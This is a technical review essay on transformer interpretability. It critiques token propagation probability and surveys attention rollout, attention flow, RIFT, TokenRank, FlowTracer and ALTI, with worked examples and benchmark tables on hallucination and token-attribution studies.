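Tang and colleagues distinguish proper propagation from over-propagation, which they blame for hallucinations. They say propagation is proper when the query-key eigenvalues have a non-zero mean and a small variance, and that over-propagation occurs when the mean is non-zero and the variance becomes "polarized". It is hard to find a meaning of "polarized" that fits the theory.

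If it means large, the theory implies the opposite, because a very large spread lowers the probabilities whether the tokens follow a random walk or are independent. That would be under-propagation.

It could instead mean extremely small, which would concentrate the probabilities on a few positions. But a small variance with a non-zero mean is also their condition for proper propagation. They would therefore need a threshold between small and extremely small, and the limits they take from Bao and colleagues don't supply one.

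A third possibility is that the eigenvalues split into two groups. Suppose 96 of 128 eigenvalues are 0.5 and the other 32 are −0.5. Both the sum and the sum of squares are then 32. The closed formula depends on the eigenvalues only through these two sums, so it gives the same curve as for any smooth spread of 128 eigenvalues with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The formula therefore can't distinguish two groups from a smooth spread, so it can't explain why two groups would cause hallucinations.

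The argument that proper propagation helps a model has a gap as well. It relies on a 2021 result by Dong and colleagues on rank collapse, in which stacked attention layers make the vectors at all positions identical. A large query-key matrix slows this down, and Tang and colleagues, following Bao and colleagues, argue that a large trace forces the matrix to be large:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{tr}(W)|}{\sqrt d\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}\le\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_2$$

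This inequality fails if *W<sub>QK</sub>* and Σ are both the identity matrix. With *d* = 128, the left side is 11.3 and the right side is 1. The inequality holds if the right side uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The more serious limit is that Dong and colleagues' result applies to networks without a residual stream or feed-forward blocks. A real transformer has both, and the residual stream already helps keep positions distinct.

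It is also unclear whether a remedy should scale the query-key matrix up or down. Doubling the matrix doubles every logit and every eigenvalue. In "the cat slept", this raises the score of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87. In the table of normally distributed logits, moving from a standard deviation of 1 to 2 cuts the share of active tokens from 84% to 69%. Doubling the matrix therefore lowers propagation probability but concentrates attention, and halving it does the reverse. Scaling the whole matrix would not both lower the probabilities and reduce dependence on a few tokens. A method that changes some eigenvalues more than others could avoid this conflict.

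### Results for TAME

Tang and colleagues report that TAME reduces the percentage of hallucinated objects, and later comparisons also show a reduction. Zhang and colleagues list it among many methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of the figures below come from CHAIR, a benchmark that checks the objects named in captions against those in the pictures. The last column is the total score on four tests from another benchmark, MME, which cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects.

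| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Real objects mentioned | MME total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 565 |
| OPERA | 47.0% | 14.6% | 78.5% | 549 |
| TAME | 41.3% | 12.2% | 74.4% | 634 |
| MCA-LLaVA | 38.0% | 10.9% | 76.6% | 650 |
| EAH | 36.4% | 9.9% | 74.9% | 604 |

TAME cuts the share of captions with a hallucination by about a fifth and does better than OPERA. Shorter captions alone don't explain the improvement, since average length falls only from 102 to 99 and the captions include nearly as many of the real objects. Results vary with the setup, though. Sun and colleagues measured 44.1% for OPERA, against 47.0% here, from a similar starting point. That difference is smaller than the gap between OPERA and TAME, but it suggests that a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one method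 is better than another.

These results suggest that TAME is useful, but they provide little evidence about token propagation probability. Any benefit from TAME has to come through the attention scores, whatever it does to the eigenvalues. The probability may have helped researchers choose which change to make, but the model doesn't use it in its computation.

Methods based on other ideas also reduce hallucinations. MCA-LLaVA changes how the model encodes positions, and EAH replaces attention heads. Both produced fewer hallucinations than TAME in this comparison. If reducing hallucinations confirmed the explanation behind a method, it would confirm several different explanations at once.

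Sun and colleagues test more closely whether the variance matters. They use token propagation probability to measure how localized attention is, and return to the random-walk assumption instead of assuming that tokens are independent. Their method, AIR, has two parts. The first rescales the query-key weights and evens out the attention matrix, which they justify with the theory. The second picks the 20 heads most involved in hallucinations. When one of these heads gives too much attention to text, AIR multiplies its scores for text tokens by 0.1 and its scores for image tokens by 3.5.

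| Parts of AIR in use | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.8% | 13.7% |
| Reducing the variance | 48.6% | 12.1% |
| Moving attention from text to image | 32.1% | 9.9% |
| Both | 28.8% | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement came from moving attention to the image, which relies on attention scores and an intervention rather than on propagation probability. Sun and colleagues found the 20 heads by removing heads one at a time and measuring how the probability of hallucinated words changed.

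This isn't a replication of TAME, because much of the variance step acts on the attention matrix after softmax. For example, it subtracts the diagonal's average from every diagonal entry. The theory concerns the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix multiplied by the token covariance, and doesn't cover changes to the diagonal of the attention matrix. The small gain therefore isn't evidence for or against the theory.

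Tests on the supposed anchors themselves provide little evidence. Zhang and colleagues discuss Vissink, a method that moves attention away from image tokens that act as sinks. They report that it helped on short questions but made captions worse, and they conclude that such tokens are essential for understanding context. In their results, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.2% to 14.5%. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so I would not conclude from them that the tokens hold essential content.

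### A coarser version of the same scores

The logarithm of a token's score *s<sub>i</sub>* equals its logit *z<sub>i</sub>* minus a constant that is the same for every token in the row, and the constant cancels when we subtract the mean. With *g* for the geometric mean of the scores in the row,

$$z_i-\bar z=\ln\frac{s_i}{g}\qquad\text{so token } i \text{ is active when}\qquad \frac1e\le\frac{s_i}{g}\le e^{\,T-1}$$

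In "the cat slept", the geometric mean of the three scores is 0.24. Dividing this by *e* gives 0.09, which is the score of "the", so "the" only just counts as active.

The activity test is therefore a threshold on attention scores. In a long input, where the upper limit rarely matters, it splits the tokens in each row into a higher-scoring active group and a lower-scoring inactive group, and discards the ranking within each group.

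The threshold can also be very low. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, one of which takes 96% of the attention, a token needs only about 0.0016% of the attention to count as active. This could help someone see which tokens compete for attention once a sink has taken most of it, but ranking the scores without the sink would give the same information in more detail.

If the aim is to find out how strongly a token's score responds to a change in its logit, softmax already has an exact answer:

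$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_i}=s_i(1-s_i)$$

This is about 0.22 for "cat" and about 0.08 for "the". The exact derivative takes one multiplication for a real prompt, so there is little reason to use an approximation that gives only "yes" or "no".

| | Attention score | Token propagation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A pair of tokens in one prompt | A position, over many inputs |
| Covers several layers | No | No |
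| Uses value vectors | No | No |
| Includes the residual stream | No | No |
| Is a weight in the head's output | Yes | No |
| Has a formula based on the model's matrices | No | Yes, under strong assumptions |

Both measures leave out the same parts of the layer, but attention scores are easier to extend. Kobayashi and colleagues could multiply a score by the length of the projected value vector because the score is a weight in the head's sum. A propagation probability isn't a weight on any vector, so multiplying it by the same length gives a number that corresponds to no part of the computation.

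The same problem arises across layers. Suppose a token is active with probability 0.8 in one layer, and a token that attends to it is active with probability 0.5 in the next. The product, 0.4, isn't the probability that content passes through both layers, because the two events may depend on each other and an active token can have almost no weight in either layer.

Averaging over inputs also makes the measure unsuitable for explaining a particular answer. Position 600 may hold a full stop in one caption and a noun in another, so its probability averaged over a thousand captions can't show that the full stop in one caption led to the answer "car".

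Token propagation probability offers only one thing that attention scores don't, which is a formula based on the model's matrices. In principle, the formula could predict a head's behaviour from two sums, without running the model on any text. But besides the problems with its assumptions about tokens, it leaves out rotary position encoding, which LLaVA-1.5 and many other current models use. This encoding rotates each query and key, two entries at a time, by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the logit depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

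Take a pair of entries whose query-key matrix is the identity. Its trace is 2. Rotating the query relative to the key by an angle φ turns the matrix into a rotation matrix with trace 2 cos φ:

| Relative angle | Trace | Direction in the random-walk theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | Active tokens late in the input |
| 90° | 0 | No preference |
| 180° | −2 | Active tokens early in the input |

The same weights therefore fall into different regimes at different distances, and each pair of entries rotates at its own speed. A single trace for the whole head can't describe this variation. Counting active tokens avoids the problem if the researcher takes the logits after the rotation, but the count then comes from the same numbers as the attention scores, so it lacks the formula's advantage.

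### An experiment that would decide

The two measures rank tokens alike within a row, so a useful test has to compare how they combine many heads. Suppose a layer has 32 heads. Token A gets a score of 0.96 in one head and is inactive, with almost no attention, in the other 31. Token B gets 0.01 and is active in every head. A ranks higher by average attention score (0.03 versus 0.01), but B ranks higher by the share of heads in which the token is active (100% versus 3%). Knockout can show which token affects the output more.

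A good test would use LLaVA-1.5 captions with one hallucinated object, since these are also relevant to the claim about anchors. The researcher would keep the caption fixed up to the hallucinated word, block the last position's attention to one earlier token at a time over a window of about a fifth of the layers, and measure the change in the log-odds of the hallucinated word. Grouping the 576 image tokens into 36 blocks of 4 × 4 would keep the number of runs manageable and reduce the risk that blocking has little effect because neighbouring tokens carry similar information.

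For each caption, the researcher would then calculate the rank correlation between these effects and several predictors, using the same layers for all of them:

- the average attention score
- the attention score multiplied by the length of the projected value vector
- the share of heads and layers in which the token is active
- the token propagation probability of its position, estimated from other captions
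- the position alone

The comparison should include token position, because a probability defined for positions might do well only because it reflects the greater importance of recent tokens. Repeating the test with attention scores set to zero after softmax would show how much the results depend on rescaling, and repeating it without the first token would show how much they depend on the largest attention sink.

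There would be good reason to think token propagation probability describes information flow if it predicted the effects better than attention scores did across most captions, or if it improved the prediction when added to them. Testing whether over-propagation causes hallucinations requires a separate comparison between pairs of tokens with similar average attention and similar positions but different shares of active heads. If it does, blocking the more active token in each pair should lower the probability of the hallucinated word more than blocking the other token does. It should also lower that probability more than it lowers the probability of correct words in the same caption.

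## What happens when attention scores are combined across layers?

Attention scores and token propagation probability describe a single layer, but content usually passes through many layers before it affects the output. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine the scores from all layers into one number per input token. Attention rollout multiplies the scores along each route through the layers and adds up the results. Attention flow treats the scores as pipe capacities. Both methods became standard baselines, although the original tests didn't cover decoders, the models that now generate text.

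### Two layers and three tokens

Suppose a model has two layers, and both have these attention scores under a causal mask:

| Receiving position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the last layer, position 3 gives 0.6 of its attention to position 2, which the first layer has already made a mix of 0.6 token 1 and 0.4 token 2. So 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of position 3's attention leads back to token 1 through position 2. Another 0.2 comes through position 1, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 comes through position 3 itself, which gives token 1 a total of 0.60. Multiplying the two layers' attention matrices does this calculation for every token, and gives position 3 scores of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 for tokens 1, 2 and 3.

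This product leaves out the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema account for it by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The rows become (1, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Multiplying the averaged matrices gives attention rollout, in which position 3 has weights of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36 on positions 1, 2 and 3.

Attention flow starts from the same averaged matrices and treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe split its capacity. Between position 3 and token 1, the pipes can carry 0.1 through position 1, 0.3 through position 2 and 0.1 through position 3, for a total of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.6 each for tokens 2 and 3. These totals don't add up to 1 because the algorithm computes each token's flow separately, with the network's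 full capacity available each time.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's scores alone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product of the two matrices | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Token 1 ranks first under the plain product and last under rollout and flow, although all three rules use the same attention scores. The ranking depends on how each rule treats the residual stream, and the weight of one half is assumed, not measured in the model.

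### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on their model for predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. The last layer's attention scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of replacing each token, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46 for the last layer's scores, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

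That is a large improvement over the last layer, but the first layer's scores already reached 0.69 for replacement and 0.53 for gradients. Rollout through six layers therefore did barely better than the first layer alone. Flow had a clearer advantage, but only for gradients. On a small version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, all the methods did badly. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's scores, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

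Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens of the input in a decoder, and that users should first correct for the number of positions each token can attend to. Later work has shown that this bias is serious.

### Why products drift to the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that under a causal mask, the plain product of the attention matrices puts more and more of its weight on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so any share that leads back to token 1 stays there. Every other position gives at least a little attention to position 1, because softmax never produces an exact zero, so each added layer moves some of the remaining share to token 1.

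In the three-token example, token 1's share of position 3 is 0.20 after one layer, 0.60 after two, 0.93 after four and 0.998 after eight. In general, the share of any later token *j* after *t* further layers is at most

$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks exponentially with depth, and it shrinks faster for tokens further from the start.

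The mask affects where the weight ends up or how fast it gets there. If each position can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the weight still converges on the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If all positions can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the weight converges on the prefix as a whole, and each prefix token keeps a share.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues analyse one that subtracts a fixed amount *m* from the logit for every token of distance. The scores within a layer then fall steadily with distance, but the combined weight across *t* layers peaks at a distance of roughly *t*/(*e<sup>m</sup>* − 1). With *m* = 0.5, the peak is about 49 tokens back after 32 layers and 99 tokens back after 64. These figures are approximate because the result holds only up to constant factors.

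Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a query item among eight labelled items. Although the right answer was equally likely to be at any position during training, the trained networks did better when it came early, and the gap grew with the number of layers under every position encoding tested.

They connect the theorem to attention sinks, since sinks tend to form on the same tokens where the product converges. The connection is suggestive, but a sink is a high score within one layer. The theorem would hold even if every layer spread its attention evenly, so it doesn't explain why a single head would give the first token a score of 0.9.

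### Why trained models do not collapse

The theorem covers attention-only networks. Trained language models also have a residual stream, and their measured influence doesn't concentrate on the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found broad, often U-shaped profiles, in which the earliest and latest tokens had more influence than those in the middle.

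Adding a residual stream with a fixed weight isn't enough to explain this. With the averaged matrices of attention rollout, token 1's share in the example grows more slowly, but it still reaches 0.54 after four layers, 0.86 after eight and 0.96 after twelve. What matters is how much attention contributes over all the layers together. Write λ<sub>t</sub> for the weight of attention in layer *t*, *A* for that layer's attention matrix and *I* for the identity matrix. Each layer then contributes the matrix

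$$R_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t\,A_t$$

and the combined rollout is the product of these matrices. The plain product has λ = 1 in every layer, and Abnar and Zuidema's rollout has λ = ½. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that if the weights add up to infinity as the network gets deeper, the first token takes everything. If they add up to a finite number, every token keeps some share of its own position. Suppose the weight in the example starts at one half and halves with each layer. Position 3 then keeps about 0.39 of token 3 however many layers follow.

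They estimate λ from the lengths of the vectors. With *X<sub>t</sub>* for the residual stream after layer *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* for what attention adds to it,

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X_t\rVert+\lVert a_t\rVert-\lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

If the residual stream vector has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it, the new length is 10.05 and λ is about 0.05, a tenth of the usually assumed 0.5. In the example, 24 layers with λ = 0.05 leave position 3 with shares of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.38 for tokens 1, 2 and 3. With λ = 0.5, token 1's share would be more than 0.99.

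At any realistic depth, the causal mask shifts a rollout's weight to early tokens, while a strong residual stream and most position encodings keep weight near the end of the sequence. Together, these effects can produce the U shape.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers, using up to three text collections for each. They measured each input token's influence by the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to that input token, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They then computed how far the rollout's weight would have to move, as a share of the text's length, to match the measured profile.

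| Weight of attention in each layer | Average of 30 comparisons | Falcon 7B | BLOOM 176B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain product) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ½ (Abnar and Zuidema's rollout) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Measured in the model | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

If a rollout has collapsed completely onto the first token, its distance equals the average position of the measured influence. We would therefore expect a distance of about 0.6 if the rollout puts nearly everything on the first token while the model's real influence is centred a little past the middle. Using a fixed weight of one half is hardly better than leaving the residual stream out. The measured weights do much better. When the researchers turned the attention output up or down in six models, the rollout with measured weights correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards early or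 late tokens in all 24 comparisons.

These results concern average profiles. In the models whose position encoding allowed it, including Falcon and BLOOM, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text's content from the attention logits and kept only the mask and the position encoding, so the rollout hardly depends on what the texts say. It can show that the middle of a text has less influence on average, but not that "key" mattered more than "cabinets" in one sentence. The theorem doesn't show that the weights in real models would add up to a finite number at infinite depth. The improvement in the table comes from measuring the weights at the models' actual depth.

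### Following the best route

To find which words mattered in one prompt, it may be better not to add up all the routes. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, score each token by its single best route to the answer. They treat the layers as an electrical network, in which a connection with weight *c* has a resistance of 1/*c*. The weights are the same averaged matrices that rollout and flow use, with the attention scores averaged over heads. A token's score is

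$$\text{RIFT}(s)=\frac{1}{\displaystyle\min_{\text{routes}}\ \sum_{\text{layers}}\frac1c}$$

where *s* is the token's position and the minimum runs over all routes from it to the last position of the prompt. In the three-token example, the best route from token 1 runs through position 2 and has a resistance of 1/0.3 + 1/0.3 = 6.67, for a score of 0.15. Token 2 gets 0.21 and token 3 gets 0.30, which is the reverse of the plain product's order. A single weak link is enough to spoil a route, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to its resistance. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route for every token at once.

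The argument for using a single route begins with the fact that some tokens have far more routes to the last position than others. Content can only move forwards in the text, so a token near the end has few routes. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the last one and about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> from a token 100 positions back. If every connection were equally strong, rollout would grow rapidly with distance from the last position, attention flow would grow in proportion to that distance, and RIFT would be the same for all tokens.

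Attention flow has a more specific weakness, which is that it can favour tokens just because they come early in the prompt. All flow has to enter the last position in the last layer, and a token's flow can enter only from that token's position or later ones. Its flow therefore can't exceed the total weight that the last layer gives to those positions. This limit never falls towards the start of the prompt, because an earlier token's flow can enter from more positions. Jin and colleagues found that attention flow equals this limit exactly in an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, so an earlier token there never has less flow than a later one.

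### How well RIFT predicts replacement

Jin and colleagues tested the score on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. In most prompts, the model had to find a value in made-up records, such as "river: M", placed among filler text. Some of these prompts required a direct lookup, while others required following a chain of two records or picking the first of two conflicting values. The remaining prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, each answered by one word in the paragraph.

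For each prompt, they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind. They took the average size of the change in the answer's score as that token's true influence. They computed the rank correlation between these averages and each method's numbers.

| Task | Prompts | Two replacements with each other | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer position |
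|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

The third column shows how noisy the effects are, since even two replacements of the same token often give different estimates of its influence. For a fair comparison with that column, RIFT should be tested against the effect of one replacement instead of the average of two. Its agreement with that effect is 77–96% of the agreement between the two replacements. Closeness does well on the two-step lookups only because most of those prompts place the relevant records just before the question.

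The study's design gives some protection against a chance result. Jin and colleagues first expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over all routes at once, to work, but it failed in exploratory runs. They then finalized the code, the sample sizes and a rule for success before measuring any effects on the 576 new prompts in the table. RIFT beat rollout, attention flow and closeness on all nine datasets formed from these prompts, by 0.23 to 0.88.

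Attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, so a researcher could have obtained almost all of these rankings from token position alone, without running the model. It followed position less closely in Llama, where its rank correlation with closeness to the answer ranged from −0.67 to −0.55. Rollout's correlation with closeness ranged from −0.91 to −0.54. The true effects were almost unrelated to position, so scores that mostly reflect position could not predict them.

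In 94–100% of prompts, the best route from the token that held the answer stayed at that token's position, jumped once to the last position, and stayed there. In the Qwen3 models, 87% of the jumps on the made-up records happened in one layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. This resembles the late transfer to the last position that Geva and colleagues found with knockout. The obvious way to check this would be to block attention in these layers, but Jin and colleagues did not do so.

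With a single jump, RIFT mostly measures one attention score. Jin and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the highest score that the last position gave each token in any layer, averaged over heads. Its correlations were only 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's. Subtracting those gaps from RIFT's correlations leaves roughly 0.38 to 0.60, so this measure did better in every dataset than rollout, which multiplies scores through all the layers.

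### Where the evidence for RIFT is thin

In every task, the model has to find something in the prompt and return it as a single token, which favours a method that looks for one strong connection. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, and 448 of the 576 were artificial. The experiments measured influence only on the last position, so they don't cover long answers or chains of reasoning.

Much of RIFT's success also comes from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. The 12 tokens included every word of the relevant records, and such words are far rarer in a real prompt. On the made-up records, simply marking those words as relevant would give a correlation of 0.65–0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other tokens, RIFT reached only 0.19–0.33, although two replacements agreed with each other at only 0.29–0.43 there. The SQuAD results are stronger. RIFT ranked the answer word first in 115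 of 128 prompts, and its correlation was higher than that from marking the answer and the question's words (0.68 against 0.61 in Qwen3 and 0.67 against 0.60 in Llama).

The test used the size of each effect and ignored its direction. When Jin and colleagues counted changes that helped the answer as negative, RIFT's correlations fell to 0.29–0.47, still higher than the three baselines' maximum of 0.20. Replacing one token at a time also misses influence when the prompt contains the same fact twice, as in the Lima example.

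Jin and colleagues did not test rollout or attention flow with the position correction that Abnar and Zuidema had recommended for decoders. They also did not test the weights that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured, although a rollout that has nearly collapsed under a weight of one half might rank tokens quite differently under a weight of 0.05. The results are strong evidence against the standard versions in decoders, but they don't show that every method that adds up routes must fail.

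### A random walk within one layer

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) traces indirect connections within a single attention matrix. It models a walker that jumps from token to token, using the attention scores as probabilities. After one jump, the walker's probabilities of being at each token are the starting token's row of scores. After two jumps, they also depend on what the tokens it attends to attend to themselves. After many jumps, the probabilities settle to fixed values, which the paper calls TokenRank, after the PageRank method that Google used to rank web pages. The walker occasionally jumps to a random token, which ensures that the probabilities settle.

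The model never applies the same attention matrix twice in a row, so a second jump doesn't correspond to any step of its computation. TokenRank is better understood as a summary of which tokens are central in one matrix than as a record of content moving through the network.

TokenRank would be nearly useless under a causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, so a walker that reaches it stays there unless it jumps at random. In the three-token example, the TokenRank scores are 1, 0 and 0 without random jumps, and about 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06 if the walker jumps to a random token 15% of the time. Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on image models, whose tokens can attend in both directions.

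In the test closest to information flow, Erel and colleagues removed tokens from image classifiers. For each head, they ranked the image tokens, set the attention scores for the highest-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how fast accuracy fell on 5,000 images. They compared ranking by TokenRank with ranking by the total attention each token receives from all others. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, so lower numbers mean a better ranking.

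| Order of removal | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best on all four model families, but ordinary attention totals already gave most of the improvement over a random order. Following indirect connections added between 0.01 and 0.07.

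Erel and colleagues also used two jumps to find which pixels of a picture belong to the main object. Average precision on 4,276 pictures was 94.3, compared with 87.2 for a single column of scores in the same image generator and 90.5 for the best earlier method. Some of the gain may come from their new way of weighting the heads. Rollout scored 84.8, but in a different model, so its lower score is weak evidence about which method is better.

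Self-attention guidance blurs parts of a picture while a generator produces it. In another test, they used TokenRank to choose which parts to blur, which improved FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 52.5 to 50.1. The generator scored 45.8 without any guidance, so guidance made FID worse even with TokenRank.

### Flow that leads to the answer

In long reasoning texts, much of the attention goes to steps the model later abandons. FlowTracer, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, is meant to count only what reaches the final answer. It averages attention scores over heads and a range of middle layers, then builds one network in which each token connects to every later token that attends to it. Routes in this network run forwards through the text instead of upwards through the layers.

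FlowTracer first works backwards from the answer. Every answer token gets a value of 1. Each earlier token *i* gets

$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

where *W<sub>ik</sub>* is the attention that token *k* gives to token *i*. The value *h*(*i*) is large if many strong routes lead from the token to the answer. The method then rescales each connection:

$$W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The rescaled connections out of each token add up to 1, so no flow appears or disappears on the way.

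Suppose a number in the question receives attention of 0.3 from a step that the answer uses, 0.6 from an abandoned step, and 0.1 directly from the answer. The answer gives 0.5 of its attention to the useful step and 0.01 to the abandoned one. The number's combined score is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.256. After rescaling, 59% of its flow goes through the useful step, 39% goes directly to the answer, and 2% goes through the abandoned step, even though that step attends to the number most. The method therefore nearly eliminates the flow through such dead ends.

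FlowTracer divides one unit of flow among the question's tokens, sends it towards the answer, and records how much passes through each token. In solutions by Qwen3-4B, the tokens with the most flow were mainly punctuation marks, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names.

The direct test used school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. It blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let the model generate again.

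| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Right answer became wrong, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% with the most flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% with the least flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly identifies tokens that the model is sensitive to, but it is less clear that these tokens carry the reasoning. Punctuation marks and line breaks are also common attention sinks, and blocking a sink can disturb a model regardless of what the token contains. The experiment also didn't compare FlowTracer with a ranking by raw attention or by position. FlowTracer adds up all routes, as rollout does, and Jin and colleagues' findings make it important to rule out position as an explanation.

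The paper does compare flow with raw attention in reinforcement learning, where a model gets a reward for correct answers and training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. Giving 1.5 times the usual weight to the 40% of tokens with the most flow raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%, with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens. Choosing the tokens with the highest attention scores instead gave 41.3%. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, the average was 50.3% with the usual weights, 52.5% when flow determined which tokens got extra weight, and 50.9% when attention did.

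These gains show that the ranking is useful for training, but not that it describes what the model computed. In Qwen3-4B, giving extra weight to high-flow tokens of all types raised the score from 37.1% to 39.4%, while giving it only to high-flow punctuation and similar separators raised it to 38.8%. Weighting each token by its exact amount of flow lowered the score to 28.7%. A few tokens have far more flow than the rest, so the amounts seem to work for ranking tokens but not for measuring how much each one contributed.

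## What do value vectors, gradients and cut-offs add?

Rollout and attention flow use only attention scores, so they don't discount an attention sink whose value vector is tiny, and they don't show whether later layers use what a position has received. Value vectors show how much content arrives at a position, and gradients show how strongly the output depends on it. Cut-offs remove weak connections, leaving a graph small enough to read.

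### From scores to contributions

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication across layers but changed the matrices it multiplies. Their method, ALTI, writes the output of the attention step at position *i* as a sum with one vector per source token. The sum includes the residual stream and layer normalization:

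$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+b_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad T_i(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,L\Bigl(\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\,W_O^{h}v^{h}_{j}+\delta_{ij}\,x_i\Bigr)$$

δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when *j* = *i* and 0 otherwise, so the position's own vector also carries the residual stream. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, *L* is its fixed linear part, and *b<sub>i</sub>* collects the constant terms. The sum is exact, but it treats the attention scores and σ<sub>i</sub> as fixed, so it leaves out a token's effect on other tokens' scores, such as the rise in the score of "cat" when "the" is deleted.

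Kobayashi and colleagues had measured each contribution by its length. ALTI measures how close each vector comes to the total instead:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

The double bars with a 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three tokens add the vectors below. Their total is (2, 3), and the absolute values of its entries sum to 5.

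| Token | Vector | Share by length | Distance from the total | 5 minus distance | ALTI contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 43% | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| B | (−2, 0) | 27% | 7 | −2, counted as 0 | 0% |
| C | (1, 2) | 30% | 2 | 3 | 60% |

A has the longest vector but overshoots the total in its first entry, so C gets a larger contribution. B gets nothing because its vector points away from the total, even though the total would be (4, 3) without B. ALTI can miss a token's influence in this way because it measures how closely each vector resembles the result, rather than how much the result would change without the token.

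Ferrando and colleagues use absolute values because a few entries of these vectors can be extremely large, and squaring makes those entries outweigh the rest. In a vector with one entry of 100 and 767 entries of 1, the large entry makes up 93% of the squared length but only 12% of the absolute sum.

ALTI multiplies the layers' contribution matrices to follow content through the model, as rollout does with attention matrices. BERT classifies a text from the vector at a special first token, so the product's row for that position gives a score for each input token.

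### How much the value vectors help

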